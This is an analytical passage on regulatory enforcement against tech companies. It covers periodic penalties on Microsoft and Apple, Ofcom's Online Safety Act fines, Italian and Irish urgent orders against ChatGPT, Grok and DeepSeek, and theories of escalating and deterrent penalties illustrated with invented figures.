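In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position and gave it 120 days to provide competitors with the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft released some information, but the Commission considered it incomplete and the price Microsoft charged for it too high.

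Under EU competition law, the Commission imposes a periodic penalty in two decisions. The first sets a daily rate and a starting date, but the company does not have to pay yet. In the second, the Commission works out how long the company failed to comply and fixes the total.

The first decision against Microsoft, in November 2005, threatened up to €2 million a day from 15 December. In July 2006 the Commission fixed the first total. It charged €1.5 million a day for the incomplete information, from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006:

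187 days × €1.5 million = €280.5 million.

The Commission also raised the possible penalty to €3 million a day from the end of that month. The dispute was now about price. Microsoft had originally asked for 2.98% of a competitor's revenue from the product for the secret information and 3.87% for a patent licence. It cut both rates in May 2007. In October 2007 it cut them again, to a flat fee of €10,000 for the information and 0.4% for the patent licence, and the Commission accepted that it now complied.

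In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the 488 days during which it had charged too much for interoperability information, an average of about €1.84 million a day. The General Court upheld the penalty in June 2012 but cut it by 4%, to €860 million, to reflect a 2005 letter in which the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict the use of the information in open-source software until the court ruled on the original decision.

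Microsoft paid about €1.64 billion in total, more than two-thirds of it for disobeying the order. It did not fully comply until three years and seven months after the original decision. The daily penalties probably helped, since Microsoft improved its offer several times while they were accruing. But it made its last and largest concession five weeks after losing its main court case in September 2007, so the judgment may have influenced it as much as the penalties did.

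The law allowed the Commission to set a daily penalty when it made the order in 2004, but it chose to wait until November 2005. It then let seven months of penalties build up before charging Microsoft for any of them.

### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, used a simpler version of the same measure against Apple. In August 2021 it ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use payment systems other than Apple's. Apple had until 15 January 2022 to comply, after which it would owe €5 million for each week it failed to do so, up to a total of €50 million.

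Apple announced changes in January, but the ACM considered them inadequate, partly because Apple wanted developers to create a separate version of their app for the Dutch store. The ACM charged Apple €5 million a week for ten weeks, and the total reached €50 million at the end of March.

The payments then stopped because they had reached the maximum, although Apple had still not complied. The ACM said it might impose a new order with higher penalties. On 11 June 2022 it announced that Apple's latest terms met its requirements, 21 weeks after the deadline and about 11 weeks after the last payment. Apple still charged these apps a 27% commission, instead of its usual 30%, when they used another payment system.

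A weekly penalty of €5 million was very little for Apple, which had yearly sales of about $366 billion. The company took in €5 million roughly every eight minutes. Under the EU's 5% ceiling, the Commission could threaten a company of Apple's size with about $50 million a day.

Dutch law let the ACM choose the amounts but required it to set a maximum total and to keep the amounts in reasonable proportion to the interest at stake and the intended effect. A fixed maximum makes a penalty easier to defend as proportionate, but it also lets the company know exactly how much holding out will cost. In Apple's case, the prospect of a second, heavier order may have mattered more than the first €50 million. A Rotterdam court upheld the ACM's order and the penalties in June 2025.

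### Ofcom's fines under the Online Safety Act

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act requires Ofcom to send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply before imposing a fine.

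Ofcom's first three fines under the Act grew quickly:

| Date | Company | Fine for the main breach | Fine for ignoring information requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 4chan, a discussion forum | None at this stage | £20,000 |
| November 2025 | Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| December 2025 | AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites | £1 million | £50,000 |

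Ofcom did not move any one company up an escalation ladder, although the pattern resembles one. The three companies differed in size and conduct. 4chan had withheld its illegal-content risk assessment and information about its revenue, while the other two had failed to check visitors' ages properly.

Ofcom added daily penalties to two of the fines. 4chan would owe £100 a day for up to 60 days if it continued to withhold the information, so the most it could owe was:

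£20,000 + 60 × £100 = £26,000.

AVS had 72 hours to introduce effective age checks before it began to owe £1,000 a day. It would also owe £300 a day until it answered Ofcom's request, for up to 60 days.

Ofcom has also obtained changes without fining anyone. After it opened investigations into several small file-sharing services in 2025, some agreed to use software that detects known images of child sexual abuse, and others blocked visitors from Britain.

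4chan refused to pay. It has no offices in Britain, and its lawyers argue that an American company need not obey British rules about speech that is lawful in the United States. In August 2025, two months before the fine, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Ofcom says the Act covers foreign services with a significant number of British users.

Neither a larger fine nor a periodic penalty would solve this problem, because American courts have traditionally refused to collect penalties for foreign governments. Both work well against companies such as Apple or Microsoft, which have money, staff and customers in the countries that fine them.

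The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom act against a service without the company's cooperation. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with the service. If that is not enough, the court can order internet providers or app stores to block access. The court must be satisfied that the order is proportionate to the risk of harm.

Ofcom can apply for a court order if a breach continues and the company has ignored its decision or failed to pay a penalty. The Act does not require Ofcom to fine a company first. If the risk to people in Britain is serious enough, Ofcom can apply without making a final decision against the company. It had not announced an application for either kind of order by the end of 2025, when 4chan's fine was still unpaid.

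## Cases where regulators began with a ban or an urgent order

In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, issued an urgent order that took the chatbot ChatGPT offline in Italy. It sent the developer, OpenAI, its first request for information five days later. OpenAI changed its product within a month. By contrast, the European Commission fined X 785 days after its first questions. Regulators have used urgent measures in a few other cases about AI products, but when users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, the Commission and Britain's Ofcom began with investigations.

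### The restriction on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante learned of it from the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the regulator later fined OpenAI.

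The Garante's president signed the urgent order on 30 March, temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing their data, so OpenAI suspended the service there.

By then the Garante's concerns went well beyond the bug. OpenAI had not told people that it used their data to train its models, and the Garante saw no legal basis for this. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI had no way to keep out children under 13, whom its own terms excluded.

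On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine demands, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. The company had published an explanation of how it trained its models and given European users a form for objecting to the use of their data. It also asked new users for their date of birth, turned away those under 13 and required older children to confirm that a parent had agreed.

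Even after these changes, a child could enter a false date of birth. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and in the meantime it offered them a request form. None of the nine demands required OpenAI to retrain its models without Italians' data.

The last two demands fell due after ChatGPT had returned. One was for stronger age checks, and at the end of September OpenAI named the outside company that would run them. The other was for an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview and some notices without that agreement, and the Garante considered its later proposals inadequate too. OpenAI blamed its small size and the short deadline. It may also have felt less pressure once its service was back online.

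### The fine and why it fell

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its worldwide turnover for 2023:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proven legal ground for training, poor information and no age checks | €9 million |
| Disobeying the order to run an information campaign | €5.68 million |
| Failing to report the data leak to the Garante | €0.32 million |

The Garante examined whether OpenAI was at fault, which Luxembourg's regulator had not done in the Amazon case. OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not expected to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply with data protection law before it starts using people's data, whether or not its product succeeds, and found OpenAI seriously negligent. It also gave OpenAI little credit for the main breaches lasting only four months, because its own urgent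 order had ended them.

OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it sued. In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision.

The reasoning, which became public on 28 May 2026, concerns the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company uses personal data across several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment normally makes the decisions. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. That changed on 15 February 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment.

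The Garante thought it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, that a case moves to the new lead regulator if the change happens before a final decision. The judge added that if competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew who could decide the case.

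OpenAI had made ten arguments, including that the fine was unlawful and unfair in its amount, and that a second media campaign, which the Garante had ordered along with the fine, was disproportionate. The judge accepted the first argument, about competence, and did not examine the others, so the ruling did not decide whether €15 million was too much.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator can now take over the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an Italian law firm's analysis, assumes that it will. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time of the conduct. If they are right, no regulator may be able to punish breaches dating from ChatGPT's launch, and other foreign developers could escape a pending fine by setting up a subsidiary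 in time.

The Garante can appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, and PPC Land noted in June 2026 that it might still do so. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

### Ireland's court action against X

In August 2024 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using its EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September on that basis. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no lead regulator had used such powers over AI before.

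Because X conceded, the judges never had to decide whether a permanent halt would have been proportionate. X could have argued that the DPC had a milder option, because two months earlier the DPC had persuaded Meta to pause a similar plan for Facebook and Instagram posts without going to court. That pause lasted almost a year, and Meta began training in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way for users to object and technical safeguards.

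The difference is that Meta had only planned to use the posts, while X was already using them. A developer cannot easily remove people's data from a trained model, so each week of negotiation with X could have caused harm that a later order would not undo.

### Italy's block on DeepSeek

At the start of 2025, the Garante restricted the use of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days. The restriction was still in force in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum article attributes DeepSeek's effective exclusion from Italy to its failure to engage with the GDPR.

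OpenAI negotiated its return to Italy in 29 days, but DeepSeek had still not done so after more than a year. An urgent order can therefore stop a service from using people's data without making the company change its product. DeepSeek also had no EU establishment, and a dozen European regulators were investigating it separately. Under the Rome court's reasoning, it could end all of those cases at once by establishing itself in one EU country.

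The Garante used the same kind of provisional restriction in 2025 against the operator of Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026). The operator is based in the British Virgin Islands and, like 4chan in Britain, a company that far away may ignore a fine, which makes restricting its service more attractive to a regulator.

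The Garante does not treat every chatbot this way. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, €158,000 for failings that included poor information and weak protection of children, according to *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Some of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

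Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after X described new safeguards to them. European regulators also moved quickly, but with milder measures. According to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

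The Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* (2026). The order protected evidence but did nothing to stop the images. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the DSA to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). X also had to produce a special risk report on Grok.

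X changed the tool before either regulator reached a decision. It first limited image editing to paying subscribers and then, under pressure from European regulators, announced further restrictions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. A Commission official said in January that these steps had not convinced the Commission. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website. Public guides explained how to get around the restrictions.

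Neither investigation appears to have ended by early December 2026. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The case does not cover xAI because the Online Safety Act limits its scope (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*). In January, Ofcom had said that it could still ask a court to block X, but would first have to clear a "high bar" (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*).

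On 23 November 2026, two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over the sexualised images (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). They argued that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok.

### Whether the EU was too slow

Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case. Vergnolle argues that the EU may need to enforce its existing rules more vigorously instead of adding new ones, such as the ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect that week. None of the three yearly risk reports that X had published under the DSA assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks what the Commission can achieve with disinformation or addictive design if it cannot secure meaningful consequences where the content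 is so plainly illegal.

The Commission said in January that it would collect more evidence and might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Virkkunen's earlier argument that decisions must hold up in court would also apply to this case, which tests how the DSA treats a chatbot built into a social network.

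This is a reasonable answer for the first weeks, when X was changing the tool. It is weaker after June, when the restrictions had clearly failed to remove all the images. The Commission might respond that Wired found them on Grok's website and not on X, the service under investigation. Vergnolle, however, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system whose risks X had to assess. The Commission will probably have to settle this point before it can fine X over Grok.

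### How an urgent order can pass the proportionality test

A short, narrow ban can be easier to justify than a large fine, even though a ban sounds like the heaviest measure. Suppose Plover, the imaginary video platform, adds a chatbot that reveals users' home addresses to anyone who asks. The chatbot brings in 1% of Plover's sales. A regulator orders Plover to switch it off for two weeks while engineers fix it.

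The order is suitable because it stops the leak. It is probably necessary too, since a request for information would leave the addresses exposed until Plover replied, and a fine might come a year later. A milder measure that comes too late does not work as well. As for balance, Plover takes in about €27.4 million a day, so the order would cost it roughly:

0.01 × €27.4 million × 14 = €3.8 million.

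Plover can switch the chatbot back on, but nobody can make the addresses secret again. An order to shut down the whole platform would cost about €384 million and fail the necessity test, because switching off only the chatbot would protect users just as well.

The Italian order against ChatGPT had some of the same strengths. It was provisional, it covered only people in Italy, and the Garante agreed to suspend it after 12 days. Its link to a present danger was weaker, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug. In its 2024 decision, the Garante rated the failure to report the leak as a minor breach that affected at most about 440 people in Italy. The continuing problems were the training data and children's access. OpenAI might have added a notice, a form and an age question just as fast if the Garante had set a deadline for them and threatened to restrict the service if OpenAI missed it.

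No court has decided whether that would have been enough. OpenAI's lawsuit challenged the fine and the second media campaign, not the order of March 2023. The Rome judgment mentions that the GDPR lets national regulators take urgent provisional measures even when another country's regulator leads the case, although this exception could not justify the fine.

An urgent order may also end before judges can review it. Amazon sued in Luxembourg and got the corrective order suspended after about two months, twice as long as ChatGPT was offline in Italy. The prospect of court review may therefore restrain regulators less when they impose a short ban than when they impose a fine.

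An urgent order becomes harder to defend as a brief pause the longer it lasts, and the Garante's restriction on DeepSeek has lasted more than a year. To justify it now, the Garante would have to show that the companies still use Italians' data unlawfully and that no milder measure would protect people in Italy.

### What urgent orders changed, compared with fines

The table counts the time from the urgent measure, or from the opening of formal proceedings, to the change or decision described.

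| Measure | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on ChatGPT, Italy | Notice about training, objection form and age question | 29 days |
| Irish court application against X | X stopped training Grok on EU users' posts | About a month |
| Restriction on DeepSeek, Italy | Service effectively excluded, with no settlement by March 2026 | Over a year |
| €15 million fine on OpenAI, Italy | Annulled | 583 days to the fine |
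| €500 million fine and order against Apple, EU | New App Store terms | 458 days |
| €120 million fine and orders against X, EU | New checkmark label and an action plan | About 31 months |

The urgent measures against OpenAI and X worked faster, but they required steps a company can take quickly, such as publishing a notice or no longer feeding certain posts into a model. In the slower cases, Apple had to rewrite its terms for app developers, and X has to rebuild an archive. Apple changed its terms 64 days after the Commission's decision, so most of the delay came from the investigation rather than Apple's response.

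The fines on Apple and X came with corrective orders, so the payments themselves may have had little effect. In Italy the order and the fine were 19 months apart, which makes their effects easier to separate. OpenAI had made most of its changes long before the fine, and the Garante counted several of them in the company's favour when setting the amount. The fine could still have deterred other developers if it had been upheld.

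### The costs of acting first

The Garante issued its order ten days after the bug but did not establish the breaches until November 2024. A regulator that acts so early has to rely on first appearances. The Garante's own later findings supported its suspicion of serious breaches, but the leak that prompted the order accounted for only about 2% of the fine. If its suspicions had been wrong, lifting the order would not have restored the weeks OpenAI had lost.

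OpenAI also had little chance to defend itself beforehand and had to argue its case with its service already offline. A company that receives preliminary findings can correct mistakes before it suffers any penalty. The DPC avoided part of this problem by going to court, where X could make its case to judges who had no stake in the investigation. Ofcom has to hear X before it can find a breach, which is fairer to X but slower for the people in the images.

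Much of the harm from a ban falls on users. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and they lost the service for a month, including adults who would have accepted its privacy terms. A fine would have let them keep using ChatGPT, but OpenAI would have continued using their data in the same way until the Garante finished its case.

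## Why regulators start with small penalties

Regulators start with small penalties partly because they worry about losing in court, but they also have other reasons, some of which are supported by evidence that is at least as good. In March 2025, shortly before the first fines under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), three EU officials told the Financial Times that the European Commission was aiming far below the legal maximum because the rules were relatively new and the companies could still challenge the decisions in court. The newspaper's report, *EU set to limit Apple and Meta fines*, added that the Commission was trying to avoid a direct clash with Washington. An influential theory of enforcement offers another reason, which would hold even if no court could overturn a regulator's decisions.

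### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that regulators should adjust their enforcement to how each company behaves. They arranged the possible measures in a pyramid of increasing severity, with the mildest at the wide base because regulators use them most often. One of their examples goes from persuasion to a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally its loss. The regulator moves to harsher measures when a company refuses to cooperate and returns to milder ones when it complies.

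Regulators start with persuasion partly because it is cheap and leaves their lawyers free to deal with companies that refuse to comply. Many companies also intend to obey the law, and a company that is fined before the regulator has written to it may stop volunteering information and start looking for loopholes. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, describes a presumption in favour of using the lower steps until they fail.

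Persuasion works only if the company believes something worse could follow. A company that expects nothing but letters can ignore them. A regulator whose only serious penalty is closing a business has a similar problem, because the owners can guess that it won't do so over a minor breach. Penalties between these two extremes give the regulator threats it can carry out.

If companies expect judges to annul heavy penalties, they will stop fearing those penalties, and persuasion will work much less well. A run of defeats in court could push a regulator towards milder measures just as those measures became less effective.

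### Tests of the theory

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, which criticizes the pyramid, calls it arguably the most influential enforcement model of recent years. But Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observed that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole, although it drew on a lot of evidence about its parts. They also distinguished two versions. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator punishes defiance and responds to compliance with leniency. The "restorative justice" version gives more weight to dialogue and fair treatment.

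Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* reports how 999 of Australia's largest businesses said they complied with competition and consumer law. In related work on the Australian competition regulator, they found that businesses which saw the regulator as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Businesses that saw it as both strong and fair did more and also had better attitudes to the law. This supports the theory, although only a minority of businesses thought the regulator behaved as the theory recommends. The results also depend on self-reports, and a business that already obeys the law may simply think better of the regulator.

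*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of punishing repeat air polluters more harshly in the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency designates repeat offenders as "high priority violators" and exposes them to high fines. The researchers built a model of when plants invest in cleaner equipment and fitted it to enforcement data. The sample covered 107,705 plants, according to Eduarda Miller Figueiredo's summary of the study for a Brazilian institute. The researchers estimated that if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but kept total fines the same, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To hold the damage constant, the agency would have to impose more than six times as much in fines.

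Letting a first violation pass can greatly reduce the fines a regulator imposes. Suppose 100 plants each have an accidental leak, and each will leak again unless its owner spends $50,000 on a new valve. If the regulator fines every leak $60,000, it imposes $6 million in fines for the first leaks, and the owners buy valves to avoid a second fine. If it fines only second leaks, the owners have the same reason to buy valves, and the regulator imposes no fines. However, owners then have less reason to prevent the first leak.

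These estimates come from a simulation, not an experiment in which the agency changed its policy. They also describe plants that inspectors visit repeatedly, so an owner can expect the next penalty fairly soon. The Commission took more than two years to fine X, and a second, heavier fine could be years away. Escalation that slow probably deters much less.

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes a government department that used its staff so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections. A regulator like that cannot respond to how each company behaves, because it does not find out in time. EU law also limits how far the Commission can follow the theory. The Commission must treat companies equally and match each fine to the breach, so it cannot fine one company ten times as much as another merely because the first was rude.

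### When a larger fine is worth less

The idea that courts cause small fines can be written as a simple model. Call the fine F, and call the chance that judges uphold it p(F), because that chance may depend on the size of the fine. The expected penalty is then:

p(F) × F.

Suppose the Commission is deciding how much to fine Plover, the imaginary video platform. The chances in this table are invented for illustration:

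| Fine | Chance that judges uphold it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 95% | €19 million |
| €100 million | 90% | €90 million |
| €150 million | 80% | €120 million |
| €200 million | 40% | €80 million |

A €200 million fine has a lower expected penalty than a €100 million fine because doubling the amount more than halves the chance that it is upheld. But the smallest fine in the table has the lowest expected penalty of all. The risk of annulment is therefore a reason to avoid the top of the range, but it does little to explain a fine near the bottom.

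The model also assumes that judges either uphold a fine or cancel it. The EU courts can replace the amount, which changes the result. Suppose that for the €200 million fine there is a 40% chance that judges uphold it, a 50% chance that they cut it to €100 million and a 10% chance that they cancel it:

0.4 × €200 million + 0.5 × €100 million = €130 million.

When judges trim excessive fines instead of cancelling them, the largest fine has the highest expected penalty. The regulator loses little by aiming high, apart from some embarrassment and legal costs. Litigation risk should make regulators more cautious where judges can only uphold or cancel a fine, as with Ofcom's fines under the Online Safety Act, though Ofcom can decide a cancelled case again.

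The best-known annulments offer little support for another assumption, that larger fines are more likely to be annulled. CSO (2026) reported an insurance broker's estimate that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. The two annulled fines it named, on Amazon and OpenAI, were annulled because of missing analysis and lack of legal competence, and either would have been annulled at a tenth of the size. A large fine may still indirectly make annulment more likely, because the company will spend more on challenging every part of the decision.

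### When a low fine fails to deter

A fine that courts uphold may still be too small to change behaviour. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a company breaks the law if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. The expected payment depends on the chance of detection and the size of the fine, and a payment far in the future deters less than one due now.

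Suppose Plover can gain €35 million from a breach. It thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught and would pay five years after the breach. It can earn 8% a year on its money in the meantime, so each euro due in five years costs it about 68 cents today. A €100 million fine then has an expected cost of:

0.5 × 0.9 × €100 million × 0.68 = €30.6 million.

Plover breaks the law because €30.6 million is less than €35 million. Under the same assumptions, a €150 million fine would deter it, with an expected cost of €40.8 million, but a €200 million fine would not, because its expected cost is only €27.2 million. The regulator can therefore fail to deter Plover by starting too low or by choosing a sum that judges probably won't accept.

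A regulator could also deter Plover without raising the fine. If Plover had to pay immediately, the €100 million fine would have an expected cost of €45 million, which would be enough to deter it. An 80% chance of detection would also be enough, even with the delay. And if the €35 million arrives evenly over five years, a corrective order after the first year would leave Plover with only €7 million. A low first fine is most likely to fail when a company makes its profit quickly and has no reason to repeat the breach, because a corrective order would then remove little of the profit and the threat of a heavier second fine would have little effect.

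In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights group EDRi doubted that the low DMA fines on Apple and Meta would change the companies' behaviour. The fines were tiny compared with the companies' turnover, but deterrence depends on how a fine compares with the gain from the breach. The Commission's decision gives no figure for how much Apple earned by keeping developers from advertising cheaper offers.

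Companies may not carefully calculate their risk of being penalized. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, question the common assumption among policymakers that higher penalties automatically produce more compliance. If managers never estimate their chances of getting caught, a larger fine will improve compliance less than the deterrence model predicts.

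### What regulators say about litigation

John Edwards, then Britain's Information Commissioner, told The Times in 2024 that he was reluctant to impose large fines because they often lead to long legal disputes, according to Computing's *ICO chief*. He said these disputes drain a regulator's resources and weaken its ability to achieve real changes. He preferred to engage with companies, and cited his office's code on children's data as a success.

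Edwards was worried about the cost of defending a fine, which a regulator has to bear even if it wins. The first GDPR fine from his office, the ICO, was small, but the London pharmacy that received it kept appealing even after winning a reduction. According to DAC Beachcroft's *Who's afraid of the big bad wolf*, the litigation lasted more than five years before the ICO won in December 2024. The law firm thinks the ICO has since become reluctant to use its powers.

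Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has similar complaints but has still imposed large fines. One of its commissioners, Des Hogan, told an Irish parliamentary committee in February 2026 that it had imposed over €4 billion in fines and that large platforms had challenged all but two of them. In the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*, Hogan calls the challenges "a difficulty" and expects the courts to overturn some decisions.

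The Commission has been more combative in public. After it fined Apple and Meta, a spokesman said it was "ready to fight in court and to win", according to Brussels Signal's *EC will defend its combined €700m fines on Apple and Meta* (2025). Regulators say such things whether or not they are nervous, so the three officials who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times are better evidence of what the Commission was thinking. They mentioned the courts, but it is impossible to tell how much the prospect of a challenge reduced the fines.

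Some companies challenge a regulator's penalty powers before they are fined. According to The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*, Meta has challenged how Ofcom calculates fees and penalties under the Online Safety Act, arguing that they should reflect only the regulated services in the countries concerned. If Meta wins, the maximum fine Ofcom can threaten will shrink before Ofcom has imposed it on Meta.

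### Other reasons to start low

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the European Commission to take some early steps, such as issuing preliminary findings, and to consider earlier breaches when setting a fine. In its DMA decision against Apple, the Commission treated recurrence as irrelevant because this was Apple's first breach. Rules like these explain why companies get a warning and why a first offender avoids a higher fine for recurrence, but not why Apple's fine was so far below the cap.

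Apple argued that the DMA was too new for any fine at all. It relied on *Clearstream*, a competition case in which the Commission found a breach but imposed no fine. The Commission answered that the DMA allows fines without earlier precedents, and that *Clearstream* involved other reasons for leniency, such as the breach having already ended. It also pointed to its many meetings with Apple before and after the rules took effect. But it still counted the newness of the law as the only mitigating circumstance.

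Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, gave the same explanation in public. "It is a new law and we understand that", she said in *EU's Ribera says Apple, Meta fines show 'learning curve' for DMA compliance* (Crofts, 2025). Officials told Crofts that the breaches had also been short and that Meta had faced complicated privacy obligations. The law's newness is the best-documented explanation. However, the Commission writes its decisions for the judges who will review them, and newness is a reason they accept. It would be unlikely to mention a fear of tariffs in a decision, even if it had one.

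A regulator with few lawyers has good reason to send letters before it opens a formal case. Hogan suggested that Ireland should consider funding legal teams to match those of the companies. But a staff shortage better explains why a regulator brings few cases than why its fines are small, because a €500 million decision takes about as much work to write as a €100 million one. The shortage affects the size of fines only if larger fines lead to longer court battles, as Edwards feared.

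**Quick compliance.** Ribera also said of the DMA that "the whole purpose of the exercise is to comply." 9to5Mac's *Apple set to face 'minimal fines' under the DMA*, which summarises a Financial Times report, attributes this emphasis to the Commission's new leadership, which took over in December 2024 and cared more about compliance than about fines in the billions. This fits the Commission's decisions to close its cases about TikTok's advertising archive and Apple's browser settings without fines once the companies had offered or made changes.

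### Pressure from Washington

The political explanation has become easier to document since 2025. The Commission had planned to decide the Apple and Meta cases that March, but the date slipped during a trade dispute with the United States, according to Michigan Public's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025). President Trump had complained repeatedly about European rules for American companies, and Meta echoed his language by comparing the decision to a "multi-billion-dollar tariff".

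The same thing happened with Google a year later. On 8 July 2026, a German report, *EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump* (2026), stated that the Commission had delayed a DMA fine on Google out of consideration for Trump. Fifteen days later, the Commission fined Google €460 million over its search results and €430 million over its Play app store, a total of €890 million. Tageblatt's *EU trotzt Trump und verhängt Millionen-Strafe gegen Google* (2026) noted that neither Ribera nor Virkkunen would explain the decision on camera.

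The United States reacted at once. Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026) reported Washington's view that the fine endangered the EU-US trade deal. The next day Trump announced a formal trade investigation and said he expected a "substantial" tariff, according to Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). In October POLITICO reported that the United States would not lower its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, in a passage that Penfrat (2026) quoted on Mastodon.

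These reports are fairly good evidence that politics affected the timing, but weaker evidence that it affected the amounts. The Commission fined Google despite the warnings, and no source gives a figure that officials first proposed and then lowered. If the size of a fine depended on nationality, Chinese companies should also face larger fines than American ones. Temu's fine was larger than X's, but TikTok, which is also Chinese-owned, paid nothing.

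### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict a small first fine, so a small first fine cannot show which one is right. They differ in what else they predict:

| If regulators start low because of | We should also see |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing in court | Lower fines where judges are stricter, and after a defeat |
| Steps in the statute | Early warnings, but first fines of any size |
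| Scarce staff | Few cases, not necessarily small fines |
| A new law | Larger fines as the law becomes settled |
| A preference for quick compliance | Little or no fine for companies that change early |
| Political pressure | Delays or lower fines for companies with a powerful government behind them |

Britain and Ireland started with the same data protection law, and companies can appeal in both countries. But by late 2024 the largest fine from Britain's ICO was £20 million, while Ireland's DPC had imposed several fines of hundreds of millions of euros. Court review alone cannot explain this difference. Slaughter and May's *Divergence, convergence and challenges* observed a wider pattern, with regulators in the EU readier than the ICO to use their powers.

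The comparison is imperfect because many large American platforms have their European base in Dublin, so the biggest cases go to the DPC. Other EU regulators can object to its draft decisions. In 2021 their objections, not a change in the courts, made the DPC raise its proposed fine on WhatsApp from at most €50 million to €225 million.

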